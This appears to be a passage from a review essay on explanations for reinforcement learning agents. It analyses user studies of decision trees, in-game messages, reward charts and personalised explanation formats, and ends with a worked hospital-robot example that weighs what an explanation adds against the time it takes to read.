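Large contrastive trees took significantly longer to use than small ones (p = 0.000004). For complete trees, the effect of size was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.048). People who can read a complete tree may therefore cope well with ten leaves instead of five, but the 36 people who failed the practice questions might have found the longer trees much harder.

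Perhaps the shorter trees didn't save time because participants had to remember part of the explanation. Someone who reaches "same as Alice" in a tree of depth 3 still has to check the vertical position and whether the way is blocked, which makes up to five questions, as many as on the longest path of a large complete tree. If that were the only reason, answers that referred to Alice should have taken longer than answers the tree gave directly. The paper lists a test of "contrast reference impact", which presumably made this comparison and found no significant effect (p = 0.60). Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may take effort, which could slow people down on every question.

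Nearly everyone could recall the rule halfway through the contrastive questions, but they had learned it only minutes earlier. A nurse who has followed a treatment protocol for years might need much less effort to understand a statement of where an agent departs from it.

### Policies too large for the screen

Narayanan and colleagues conjecture that contrastive trees could do better when the complete tree is much larger. Their largest tree had ten leaves because they limited trees to sizes that fit on a screen and that participants could use. Even the Mountain Car trees in Marton and colleagues' study averaged about 12 leaves, and the Acrobot trees averaged about 40.

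Adding more leaves to the same experiment would not be enough to test the conjecture, because Alice's rule is too simple. Replacing every "same as Alice" leaf in a contrastive tree with the four-leaf tree for Alice's rule produces a complete tree. If a contrastive tree has five leaves and at least one of them names an action, the complete tree needs at most 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 leaves. So no policy in this maze could have a small contrastive tree but need a complete tree with hundreds of leaves.

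The complete tree can be that much larger only if the known policy is complicated. Participants could hardly memorise such a policy at the start of an experiment, so researchers would need people who already know one, such as pharmacists who use the same dosing rules every day. The researchers could then test a new policy that differs from those rules in only a few cases. The result would apply only to people who know the rules, since "same as the usual rules" explains nothing to anyone else.

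The task would also have to change, because Narayanan and colleagues asked about one position at a time, so participants never needed to read a whole tree. At first, they also asked participants to describe the player's general strategy, which would have tested their reading of the whole tree, but they dropped the question after 27 responses because it seemed poorly defined.

### What people prefer

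People may prefer a fuller explanation whether or not it helps them. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method for answering questions such as why an agent moves up and then right instead of right and then up. The method simulates both routes and describes their consequences in familiar terms, such as ending up in a trap or next to a monster.

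In a pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a small grid. They chose the explanation in each pair that helped them more to understand the agent's behaviour, then said which properties had influenced their choices. They favoured explanations that gave ample information and covered the agent's strategy rather than a single action. The researchers point out that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The preference might be weaker in an environment where single actions are puzzling.

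This result seems to agree with the maze study, but a fuller explanation meant something different in each study. In the maze study, both trees determined the player's move in every state and differed only in form. In the pilot study, the explanations differed in how much information they gave about the agent. Participants also never had to use the explanations, for example to predict the agent's route, so the study can't show whether the additional information improved their understanding.

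When Narayanan and colleagues write that people "prefer" complete explanations, they mostly mean that people answered faster or found the questions easier. These two measures sometimes gave different results. When both trees were small, people found the complete one easier but did not answer significantly faster with it. When both were large, they answered faster with the complete one but did not find it significantly easier. The researchers also asked participants to compare the two kinds of tree directly, and they report a highly significant result for preference (p = 0.00001) but don't say which kind people preferred.

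## Studies of live teamwork, time pressure and expertise

Narayanan and colleagues told participants in their maze study to put accuracy before speed. But someone who shares a kitchen with an agent can't stop to study a decision tree, because the agent keeps moving. An explanation given during a task has to help enough to justify the distraction.

### Cooking with an agent

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested explanations in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots, collect the soup and serve it. A person controlled one cook and the agent the other. The kitchen had a counter in the middle, so the cooks could block each other or save time by passing items across it.

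The agent's policy has two levels. A manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as placing an onion in a pot, and a worker carries it out step by step. The explanations state the manager's choice, so they are faithful to what the agent is trying to do at that moment. But the manager picks a subtask ten times a second and doesn't plan ahead. In a pilot with eight graduate students, a constant stream of these choices overwhelmed the players. The researchers therefore showed a message only when the person was in the agent's way, or when the agent chose a subtask essential to finishing a soup, had walked a certain distance since the last message, or switched to a new subtask. They also left at least six seconds between messages.

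Of the 38 participants, 14 received no explanations, 14 could read explanations at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same sentences spoken. Everyone played four 80-second games.

| Explanations | Participants | Average score | Improvement per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 125.0 | 4.6 |
| Text | 14 | 112.9 | 8.0 |
| Speech | 10 | 116.0 | 11.2 |

People without explanations scored about 11 points higher on average than people in the other two groups. The difference was about half the typical spread between players (d = −0.51), but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 25 points with explanations to a gain of about 4. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for players like these, but the study can't show whether the messages did harm or made no difference. The researchers calculated that a sample of this size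 could reliably detect only differences of d = 0.86 or larger, in either direction.

The groups with explanations improved faster, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087 for the two groups combined). The shorter published version of *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* reports that the control group improved by 5.4 points per game instead of 4.6, with a p-value of 0.158. Its statistics are consistent with leaving out one control participant, whose score must have fallen by about six points per game. Including this participant seems to be enough to explain the lower p-value of 0.087.

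The groups with explanations may also have improved faster only because they started further behind. If the scores in the table are averages over the four games, the control group began at about 118 points and finished at about 132, while the other two groups together began at about 100 and finished at about 128. The messages may have distracted people until they learned to use or ignore them, or the groups may have differed by chance from the start. Four short games can't show whether the players with explanations would eventually have overtaken the others.

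Spoken explanations seem to have weakened the bond players felt with the agent. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 3.2 on average with speech, 4.3 with text and 4.7 without explanations. The difference remained significant after correction for testing 13 scales (p = 0.003). But the shorter version reports no significant effects on the same questionnaires, so the result needs replication.

The researchers suggest that a spoken sentence like "I'll serve the soup" sounds like a promise, which the agent breaks when the manager changes its choice a moment later. One participant in the text group also noticed that the agent often announced one task and then did another, and began to pay more attention to its actions than its messages. Text was easier to overlook, and another participant noticed the messages only in the last game. The quality of the computer voice varied between participants'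 browsers, which could also have lowered the ratings.

### What an explanation costs during a task

With six seconds between messages, a player could receive about 13 in an 80-second game. If each one took a second of the player's attention, they would take up 16% of the game. To be worthwhile, the messages would have to save at least that much time by preventing collisions and duplicated work. A player who already knows what the agent is about to do loses this time without gaining anything.

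The players' ratings of their own mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups, so either the messages were not tiring or the study was too small to detect a difference. An explanation could also slow a player down without making the game feel harder.

Reading an explanation before the game would take no time away from play, but a message such as "I'm going to get an onion" is only useful during the game. A description of the agent's habits, such as which side of the counter it usually works on, could be more useful beforehand because it stays true from one game to the next. After the game, the player might want to know why the two cooks kept colliding. None of the studies here gave people the same explanation before, during and after a task, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

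Some of the information players wanted did not exist. One participant said that real coordination would mean dividing up the tasks. The manager has no plan beyond its current subtask, so no display could have shown this person which jobs the agent would do for the rest of the game. Improving the explanation in this case requires changing the policy, and the researchers suggest building an agent that commits to a subtask for longer and has a model of its human partner.

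### Reasons attached to advice

When an agent only gives advice, the person still has to act, but may have more time to think. Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied this in *ADESSE* with a game where the player drives a taxi around a 20-by-20 grid. The player earns 10 points for dropping off a passenger and loses 1 for each step without one. A neural network predicts how many people will request a taxi in each square, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning uses the predictions to recommend where to drive.

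The explanation is a heat map of how promising each square is, based mainly on the ratio of predicted requests to available taxis. An arrow in every square shows what the agent would advise there. Darker arrows mark the squares with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values, the same measure HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. The player can also see which features, such as the weather or recent requests, contributed most to a prediction.

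Schleibaum and colleagues compared this display with five saliency maps made by LIME, a widely used method that changes the inputs and measures how the advice changes. Each of 28 participants played twelve steps with each kind of explanation, and half started with the saliency maps. Participants took an average of 38.8 seconds to choose an action with the new display and 52.8 with the saliency maps (p = 0.007; the paper doesn't state the unit, but seconds seem likely). They also rated the new display higher on all seven satisfaction questions.

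The paper's abstract lists a higher reward among the benefits, but the difference was not statistically significant (98.2 points compared with 90.2, p = 0.08). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 17. The researchers recorded how often players followed the advice, but the conference paper does not report the result. The new display could have raised rewards by leading people to follow good advice more often, without improving their understanding of the agent.

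The study also had no group that received advice without an explanation. The new display saved players time compared with five saliency maps, but seeing only the recommended move might have been faster still. The game did not continue until the player decided, whereas a driver in traffic would have to look away from the road to study the map.

The time needed to compute an explanation matters too. On the 20 by 20 grid, the new display took 1.3 seconds to generate and the saliency maps took 10 seconds. On an 80 by 80 grid, these times rose to 25.5 and 41.2 seconds. A 25-second wait would be acceptable to someone planning the next hour, but it would take up nearly a third of a game of Overcooked. The new display also grew from 840 elements to 12,840, and nobody tested whether people could still read it.

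#### When the advice is wrong

Schleibaum and colleagues assumed a rational adviser that did not try to deceive anyone. But even an honest agent can make mistakes, so a useful explanation should also help people reject bad advice. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 286 people, who answered common-sense questions about short stories with help from a virtual adviser. The adviser was not a reinforcement learning agent, and the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the study shows only how people respond to different forms of explanation.

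Seven groups each received a different type of explanation, including decision trees, counterfactuals, similar past cases and probability scores, and an eighth group received none. The adviser was wrong on five of the 14 main questions, and on those its explanation supported the wrong answer, as an honest but mistaken agent's explanation might.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, completion time, or how often people accepted right or wrong advice. It did affect how people rated the explanations. On a scale from 30 to 210, counterfactuals averaged 177 and probability scores averaged 145, while the group without explanations rated the adviser 158. Only the counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation.

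Silva and colleagues nevertheless write that explainability improves performance. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.15 between participants' ratings and accuracy, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. People who found the questions easy may also have given higher ratings. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from one type of explanation, but its results are no reason to choose a type by its ratings.

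Reading the explanations may have taken a few extra seconds, even though the study found no effect on completion time. Participants also had to read the stories and answer rating questions, so such a small difference would have been hard to detect. Those seconds could matter in a game against the clock.

### Following several agents at once

Someone supervising a team of robots has to know which robot does what, and in which order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) developed explanations for teams in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings.

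Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then helps robot 2 rescue a victim, while robot 3 clears some rubble elsewhere. The fire is always put out before the rescue, because robot 1 does both. The robots' records don't show whether the rubble was cleared before or after the rescue. The method draws a diagram with an arrow from the fire to the rescue but none between the rubble and the rescue. When a user asks when the rescue happens, the method answers that the fire must be out first and that the rubble may need to be cleared.

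Boggess and colleagues compared the new method with adapted single-agent methods, which produce a separate flow chart or explanation for each robot. In a study of summaries, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the flow charts. A study with 21 people tested answers to users' questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. Participants were significantly more accurate with the new method on all three kinds of question. They did not take longer to respond with the new method in either study.

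These results show that people can use the added information quickly, but not that it helps them manage a team, since participants only answered survey questions and never directed a robot. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the flow charts did not show how the robots coordinated and the older explanations left out anything uncertain. The study had no group that worked without explanations.

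The answers' usefulness probably depends on how much the robots' tasks depend on one another. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that the program's answer to one kind of question contained 153 conditions, all marked "may". Such an answer would be accurate but nearly useless to an operator. The study of answers used only four robots and four tasks.

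The summaries have a similar problem when no plan occurs twice, because a list of the most frequent plans then tells an operator little about what to expect. In the user study, participants saw the three most frequent plans. In a search and rescue simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Each diagram had about eight boxes, compared with 534 in the flow charts, but it described a single run, while the flow charts covered all 100.

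### Experience with games and computers

Experts may not need explanations that novices rely on. The Overcooked paper cites a 2021 experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which people worked with an agent in Minecraft. Novices performed better when they saw messages about what the agent was doing, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experts performed worse with explanations, perhaps because the extra information disrupted their play.

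The Overcooked result fits this pattern, since participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. They may have quickly worked out how to pass items across the counter and then learned little from the messages. However, the study had almost no novices, so it can't show that experience made the difference. Familiarity with games in general is also different from familiarity with this agent. To test the idea, researchers would need both novices and experts, with and without explanations.

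Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared people with different backgrounds. They showed 231 crowd workers the policy of a self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each person received it as a decision tree, a block of text, simplified and indented text, or a short program. All four formats contained the same rules, taken from a decision tree with three levels of questions, so any difference must come from the format.

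Participants first watched the car drive for a minute. They then saw four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, before and after receiving the explanation. The researchers weighted each answer by the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and counted wrong answers as negative. Someone who was wrong with 0.6 confidence before the explanation and right with 0.8 confidence afterwards would gain 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points.

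After the explanation, people given the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those given the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those given the ordinary text. On the weighted score, people given the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those given the simplified text, and people given the program scored 1.4 points higher. Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. Participants had no time limit, so the study doesn't show which format someone could use while the car was moving.

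The more computing experience people had, the worse the text did relative to the tree and the program, both in predictions and in some of the ratings. This doesn't establish that text is best for beginners, because it may still have done worse than the tree and the program for them, only by a smaller margin. Only 46 participants reported any computing experience, about 12 for each format, and they rated their own experience. The finding is a good reason to test formats on the people who will use them, but it's too weak to support a rule such as "programs for programmers".

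#### After a crash

Experience with the particular agent might also matter. Half of the participants saw an opening video that ended with the car crossing a finish line, while the other half saw one that ended in a crash, although the car followed the same policy in both. People who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude towards the agent, but they used the explanation just as well to predict what the car would do. A test suggested that they also trusted the agent less, but the data did not meet the test's assumptions.

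The paper's abstract lists seeing the crash among the factors that can affect both the perception and the usefulness of explanations, but the results support only the effect on attitude. Attitude could still matter outside the laboratory, where someone who dislikes an agent after a crash may never open its explanation, whereas Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants had to look at theirs.

### Clinicians, operators and engineers

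None of these studies tested a deployed system or recruited people who do the task for a living. Their participants came mainly from universities and online marketplaces. Schleibaum and colleagues note that their participants belonged to the same demographic group as drivers for services such as Uber, but did not require taxi-driving experience.

The only result from practitioners comes second-hand from Tambwekar and Gombolay, who cite a 2024 study with neurologists in which more explainable methods seemed to disrupt the doctors' decision-making. They summarize the study briefly and don't say whether the system used reinforcement learning or how large the effect was, so it is better treated as a warning than as evidence about any method described here.

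The lack of such evidence limits what we can conclude from the laboratory results, because professionals differ from these participants in ways that could change the results in either direction. An operator who has worked with the same agent for months already knows many of its habits and may need an explanation only when something unusual happens. An engineer might spend an hour on a saliency map that a player would ignore. Professionals are also accountable for their mistakes, which could make them read more carefully or reject advice they can't justify.

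Tambwekar and Gombolay acknowledge that people watching a simulated car may not feel the consequences of a crash, and that preferences could change over several days of use. Silva and colleagues call for studies with doctors, pilots and engineers. Such studies would also need to measure how often people choose to open an explanation, and what they leave undone while reading it.

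## Choosing which explanation a user receives

Designers have to weigh what each explanation adds against the time it takes from the task, and they can also choose to show none.

### The decision problem

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. To specify the decision, they list the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score for each combination of action and state. The cost of reading then has to come off the improvement. For an explanation x of an agent in a given environment,

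net value of x = E[score with x] − E[score without x] − cost of reading x

where E is the average over the situations the user will face. The designer should pick the explanation with the highest net value, or none if every net value is negative.

Suppose a right decision is worth 20 points more than a wrong one, and an explanation raises the share of right decisions from 60% to 75%. The explanation then adds an average of 3 points per decision. If the user loses 0.2 points for each second spent reading, an explanation that takes five seconds to read has a net value of 2 points, and one that takes twenty seconds has a net value of −1.

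A designer may not know which decision the user faces. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests weighting each possible decision problem by how likely the person receiving the explanation is to face it. Suppose a video raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on questions about an agent's goal but doesn't help with questions about its failures, while a picture of what the agent expected raises accuracy by 5 points on goal questions and 15 on failure questions. If 70% of a user's questions are about goals and the rest are about failures, the video raises average accuracy by 14 points and the picture by 8. If only 40% are about goals, the video raises it by 8 points and the picture by 11.

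Before recruiting participants, researchers can calculate the most that any explanation could improve a user's score. Guo and colleagues compare an ideal user, who draws every correct inference from the available information, with one who knows only how often each state occurs. If a robot completes 95% of its deliveries, someone who always predicts success is right 95% of the time, so no explanation can add more than 5 percentage points to their accuracy. The possible gain would be larger if a missed failure lowered the score more than a false alarm did.

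Researchers next collect people's decisions without an explanation and calculate how much of the available information those decisions leave unused. They then measure what people gain from the explanation. Guo and colleagues applied these steps to two earlier experiments with text classifiers. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps of important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, and none of the explanations raised accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's unaided judgements had missed, and researchers could have found this in advance by running a pilot without explanations.

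Most user studies of reinforcement learning agents estimate only the gain from an explanation, as an average for one task in one environment. Lage and colleagues' simulated users give a rough estimate of the most a reader could learn, but only for a reader with fixed inputs. Several studies record how long people take but don't establish how to weigh that time against the gain. The Overcooked experiment comes closest to measuring net value, because the team's score already reflects the time players spent on the messages.

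No study seems to have measured how changing only one property of the environment affects the net value of an explanation. We also don't know how often real users face each kind of question, or how much it harms them to act on a false belief about an agent. Saulières describes a 2020 system by Li and colleagues that represents each explanation by its content, effect and cost, and shows one only when necessary, but someone still has to supply the numbers for effect and cost.

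### A fixed rule

Designers could use a fixed rule to choose explanations, such as "for questions about priorities, show reward charts if the reward has several parts that users understand". Engineers can check such a rule before the agent goes into use, and it needs no data about individual users. Some of its conditions, such as the reward having several parts, follow from how the explanation methods work.

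Saulières's 2026 survey looks like a starting point for such a rule. It sorts methods by how they explain and by what they explain, which can be a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. A designer who expects questions about single actions can use it to choose between methods that show which features influenced the agent and methods that show what the agent predicts will happen. Designers have far fewer options for sequences, because the survey classifies 176 works as explaining policies and 90 as explaining actions, but only 13 as explaining sequences.

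This matching is not based on user data, because Saulières sorted the methods by what they do rather than by how well people perform with them. Saulières also lists comparing the methods as a need. Of 238 papers, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning. Some of these comparisons involve no users, such as a benchmark that scores feature-importance methods on fidelity, stability and computing time. A designer can therefore use the survey to find methods that address a question, but not to tell which of them will help someone answer it.

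A rule that ranked the explanation methods would be mostly guesswork, because they haven't been compared for most combinations of environment and task. Reward charts have worked better than clips for questions about preferences in two environments, and videos have worked better than charts of predicted rewards for questions about goals in one. An explanation that seems to suit the task can also fail, as the crash explanations did in *ACTER*.

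However, ruling out an explanation takes less evidence than ranking those that remain. For example, a designer can reject a reward chart with a single bar without running a user study. The designer can use the rule to shorten the list, then test the remaining explanations on a few of the intended users.

### Letting users pick

Designers have to guess a question that the user already knows. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai and Amir (2025) object that most explanations reflect their developers' intuition about what needs explaining, whereas social science research describes a good explanation as a dialogue. Their tool, which let people search for clips in Frogger and on the highway, translates each search into temporal logic (a formal language for statements about the order of events) and finds the clips that match.

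People have to learn to use such a tool. In the usability study in *ASQ-IT* (2023), participants without a background in AI first learned about the highway and explored the interface. They then chose the search that would produce a given video, the search that matched a written description, and the description that matched a given search. These exercises test whether people can express a question, but not whether they will think of the right one, and users who don't suspect a fault have no reason to search for it.

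Letting users choose between kinds of explanation carries a different risk. They may pick the one they like, and in the Ms. Pacman goal test, people's ratings did not track their accuracy. Suppose three explanations lead to accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, and a third of users like each one best. If liking is unrelated to accuracy, letting users choose gives an average of 60%, while giving everyone the third explanation gives 70%. Choice does better than 70% only if people tend to like what works for them.

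Users who choose their own explanations are more likely to correct a poor choice when they soon find out whether they were right. A driver who follows a misleading map into a roadblock has a reason to try another kind of explanation, while someone who misjudges an agent's goal may never find out. Choice also does little harm when tests have shown that the options are about equally accurate, since users might as well have the one they are most willing to open.

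### Learning what suits each person

A system could choose explanations based on how well people perform with each kind, rather than which kind they like. If some people reason better with diagrams and others with sentences, a single format will serve some of them poorly even if it produces the best average performance.

*The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) tested this idea with a simulated self-driving car. Seventeen people directed the car through a city by choosing a turn at each junction. The car suggested a direction and justified it with a sentence, a saliency map or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the researchers told participants that the explanation for a wrong suggestion would mention something irrelevant, such as the radio station.

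Participants liked the sentences best on average and accepted wrong advice less often with them than with the saliency maps. However, five of the 17 did best with a map or a tree, and several participants did worst with their favourite format. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that explanations need to adapt to the individual.

Chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion explained in sentences and a 40% chance of accepting one explained with a map or a tree, and receives five wrong suggestions in each format. About 23% of people, or four in 17, would appear to do best with a map or a tree, even though sentences are better for all of them. To show that the best format differs between people, researchers would have to find each person's best format in one session and check that it is still the best in another.

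#### Balancing liking against mistakes

The full study is *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), which the group first presented at HRI 2024, a human-robot interaction conference. In its first part, 30 people used all three formats. They again preferred the sentences, and accepted wrong advice less often with them than with the maps. The trees took the longest to read, but people who had just made a mistake were less likely to make another straight away with a tree. There was no sign that people did better with their favourite format, which is a further reason not to let users choose by preference.

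For the second part, the researchers built a system that chooses a format at every junction. It counts how often each person rejects a format and how often they take a wrong turn with it. From these counts it calculates two sets of probabilities, one favouring the formats the person likes and the other favouring those with which they make few mistakes. It then mixes them:

P(format) = λ × P(format by liking) + (1 − λ) × P(format by performance)

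The weight λ comes from a neural network that predicts where the person will turn. It is high when the network predicts the correct turn, so the system gives more weight to what the person likes when a mistake is unlikely. Suppose a sentence has a probability of 60% based on what the person likes and 30% based on performance. If λ is 0.8, the system shows the sentence with a probability of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. If the network predicts a mistake and λ falls to 0.2, the probability is 36%.

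Sixty people took part, and each used this balanced system and one alternative.

| Alternative | People | Wrong advice accepted | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking only | 12 | Less with balanced system (p = 0.018) | Fewer with balanced system (p = 0.038) |
| Random format | 12 | Less with balanced system (p = 0.033) | No significant difference (p = 0.15) |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference (p = 0.15) | No significant difference (p = 0.31) |
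| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference (p = 0.87) | No significant difference (p = 0.38) |

The comparison with the liking-only system is the most informative. While driving, people more often said they wanted to keep the formats that the liking-only system gave them (p = 0.020), yet they accepted more wrong advice with it. The evidence is weak, though, because Silva and colleagues report 20 tests across the four comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Five tests have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one, so there is probably some real effect. However, none of the five would remain significant after the simplest correction.

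The results give no reason to prefer the balanced system to giving everyone sentences. Silva and colleagues describe the balanced system as no worse, but a comparison with 12 people could easily miss a meaningful difference. They estimate that the whole study would have needed more than 240 participants.

The system also has to know the right turn to count mistakes, and an agent that knows the right turn could take it itself. But sometimes the right answer becomes known only afterwards, for example when the car reaches a roadblock. A system could learn from such outcomes which explanations help a person, and apply this at later junctions. Silva and colleagues also argue that personalisation saves designers from running a separate study to find the best format for each new domain.

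Neither study used a reinforcement learning agent. The car found its route with an ordinary search program, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. Wrong suggestions always came with irrelevant reasons, so participants could succeed by looking for irrelevant reasons. A real agent's saliency map or decision tree doesn't mark errors so clearly.

#### Adapting to what the user already knows

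A system can also adapt the content of an explanation instead of its format. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) tested this with a simulated rescue robot and five types of supervisor, each with different false beliefs. One type thinks that refuelling is unnecessary and that puddles can damage the robot. The system doesn't know the supervisor's type, so it watches which of the robot's steps the supervisor marks as unexpected.

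Suppose there are only two types of supervisor, both equally likely, and a step surprises 90% of the first type and 10% of the second. If the supervisor marks the step as unexpected, the probability that they belong to the first type rises from 50% to 90%. The system then picks messages by adding up the penalties for sending them and for leaving steps unexplained, much as in the decision problem above.

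In the user study, 20 people received personalised messages, and another 20 received messages meant to make the robot's behaviour clear to every type of user. The personalised group finished sooner (101 seconds compared with 120), found fewer steps puzzling at the end (0.65 compared with 1.45), and scored higher on a quiz about the task (3.45 out of 4 compared with 2.60). All three differences were statistically significant.

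The conditions suited the system unusually well, because Soni and colleagues gave each participant the false beliefs of one of the five types, and the system had learned about those types from thousands of simulated answers. Real users' misunderstandings won't fall as neatly into known types. Still, what a user already knows is a more promising basis for personalisation than a preference for diagrams, because there is a clear reason why prior knowledge should matter.

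### Showing several explanations together

A designer who can't predict what a user will ask could display several explanations and let the user find the answer among them. In the highway environment, COViz and reward charts worked better together than either did alone.

The extra reading that a combination of explanations requires can cancel its benefit, and users may dislike the combination even when it helps them. In Soni and colleagues' study, supervisors who received the messages for every type should have had whatever they needed, yet they had more unexplained steps than supervisors who received only the relevant messages. The first group may have overlooked or forgotten the important ones.

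Extra information can help a reader even when an ideal reader could do without it. Guo and colleagues tested this with an audit in which the reader had to judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The explanations listed between one and five of the model's most important internal features. An ideal reader gained almost nothing beyond the third feature, but the actual reader's accuracy gain kept rising, from 2 percentage points with three features to 4 with five. The actual reader was a language model standing in for a person, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of fatigue or time pressure.

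To reduce the burden on users, designers can show one explanation first and the others on request, or combine only explanations that describe the same decision, such as COViz and the charts. If the others appear only on request, users still have to choose, and those who are wrongly confident won't ask for more. Designers should therefore start with the explanation that does best in tests, and show a second automatically when a mistake would be serious and the user has time to read it.

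### An illustration: one robot and two users

In a hypothetical example, a hospital delivery robot's reward has three components: delivering quickly, keeping its distance from people, and saving battery. At a junction, it can take a short, crowded corridor or a long, quiet one.

| Expected reward from | Short corridor | Long corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 12 | 7 | +5 |
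| Distance from people | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Battery | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Q-value (total) | 7 | 2 | +5 |

An engineer has a day to decide whether the robot is ready for release, and one of her questions is whether it gives enough weight to people's safety. She can't tell from a clip of the robot entering the crowded corridor, because the robot might be saving time or battery. The chart shows that speed alone outweighs the loss of distance from people, and she can look for junctions where this trade-off is unacceptable.

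A reward chart suits the engineer because the reward has components she understands, and those components favour different actions. The evidence for this choice is moderate, because the participants in the studies that favoured reward charts were not engineers checking a product. The engineer should also confirm that the learning rule makes each bar a sound forecast of that component's future reward.

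She also needs to know how the robot will behave on wards where it has not trained. The range of states the robot could meet matters most here, so clips from many starting points are the natural choice. The evidence for them is weak, because Frost and colleagues' small study found only a limited benefit. If she then suspects that a particular event triggers bad behaviour, she can search for that event, though the support for this comes from one small study with graduate students.

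The robot has stopped in a corridor, and the operator has ten seconds to decide whether to take control. Gyevnar and Towers warn that an explanation built to help a researcher find faults may not help an end user judge when to trust the agent. The operator needs to know why the robot has stopped and what it will do next, not how it values its battery, so a sentence such as "Waiting for a bed to pass, then continuing straight on" is the best candidate.

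Suppose he makes the right decision 80% of the time without help, and a wrong one delays deliveries by 60 seconds. The sentence takes three seconds to read and raises his accuracy to 90%, which saves six seconds on average, a net gain of three. The chart takes nine seconds to read and raises his accuracy to 92%, which saves 7.2 seconds, a net loss of 1.8. An experienced operator who is already right 94% of the time might reach 96% with the sentence. That would save only 1.2 seconds, less than the time it takes to read, so he should see no explanation unless he asks.

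The choice of explanation for the operator depends on the time limit and the question, and the evidence for this choice is weaker than the evidence for the engineer's chart. The Georgia Tech drivers did better with sentences than with saliency maps, but they were looking for planted clues and had no ten-second limit. In Overcooked, short messages about the agent's current subtask did not raise the team's score. The hospital would need to test the sentence against no explanation, with its own operators working under a time limit.

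Changing the robot would affect the two users differently. If its designers had trained it with a single reward for completed deliveries, the engineer would have no reward components to compare, but the operator's sentence could stay the same. If the robot kept its three reward components but changed its plan every second, the engineer could still use her charts, but the operator's sentence would be out of date before he finished reading it.
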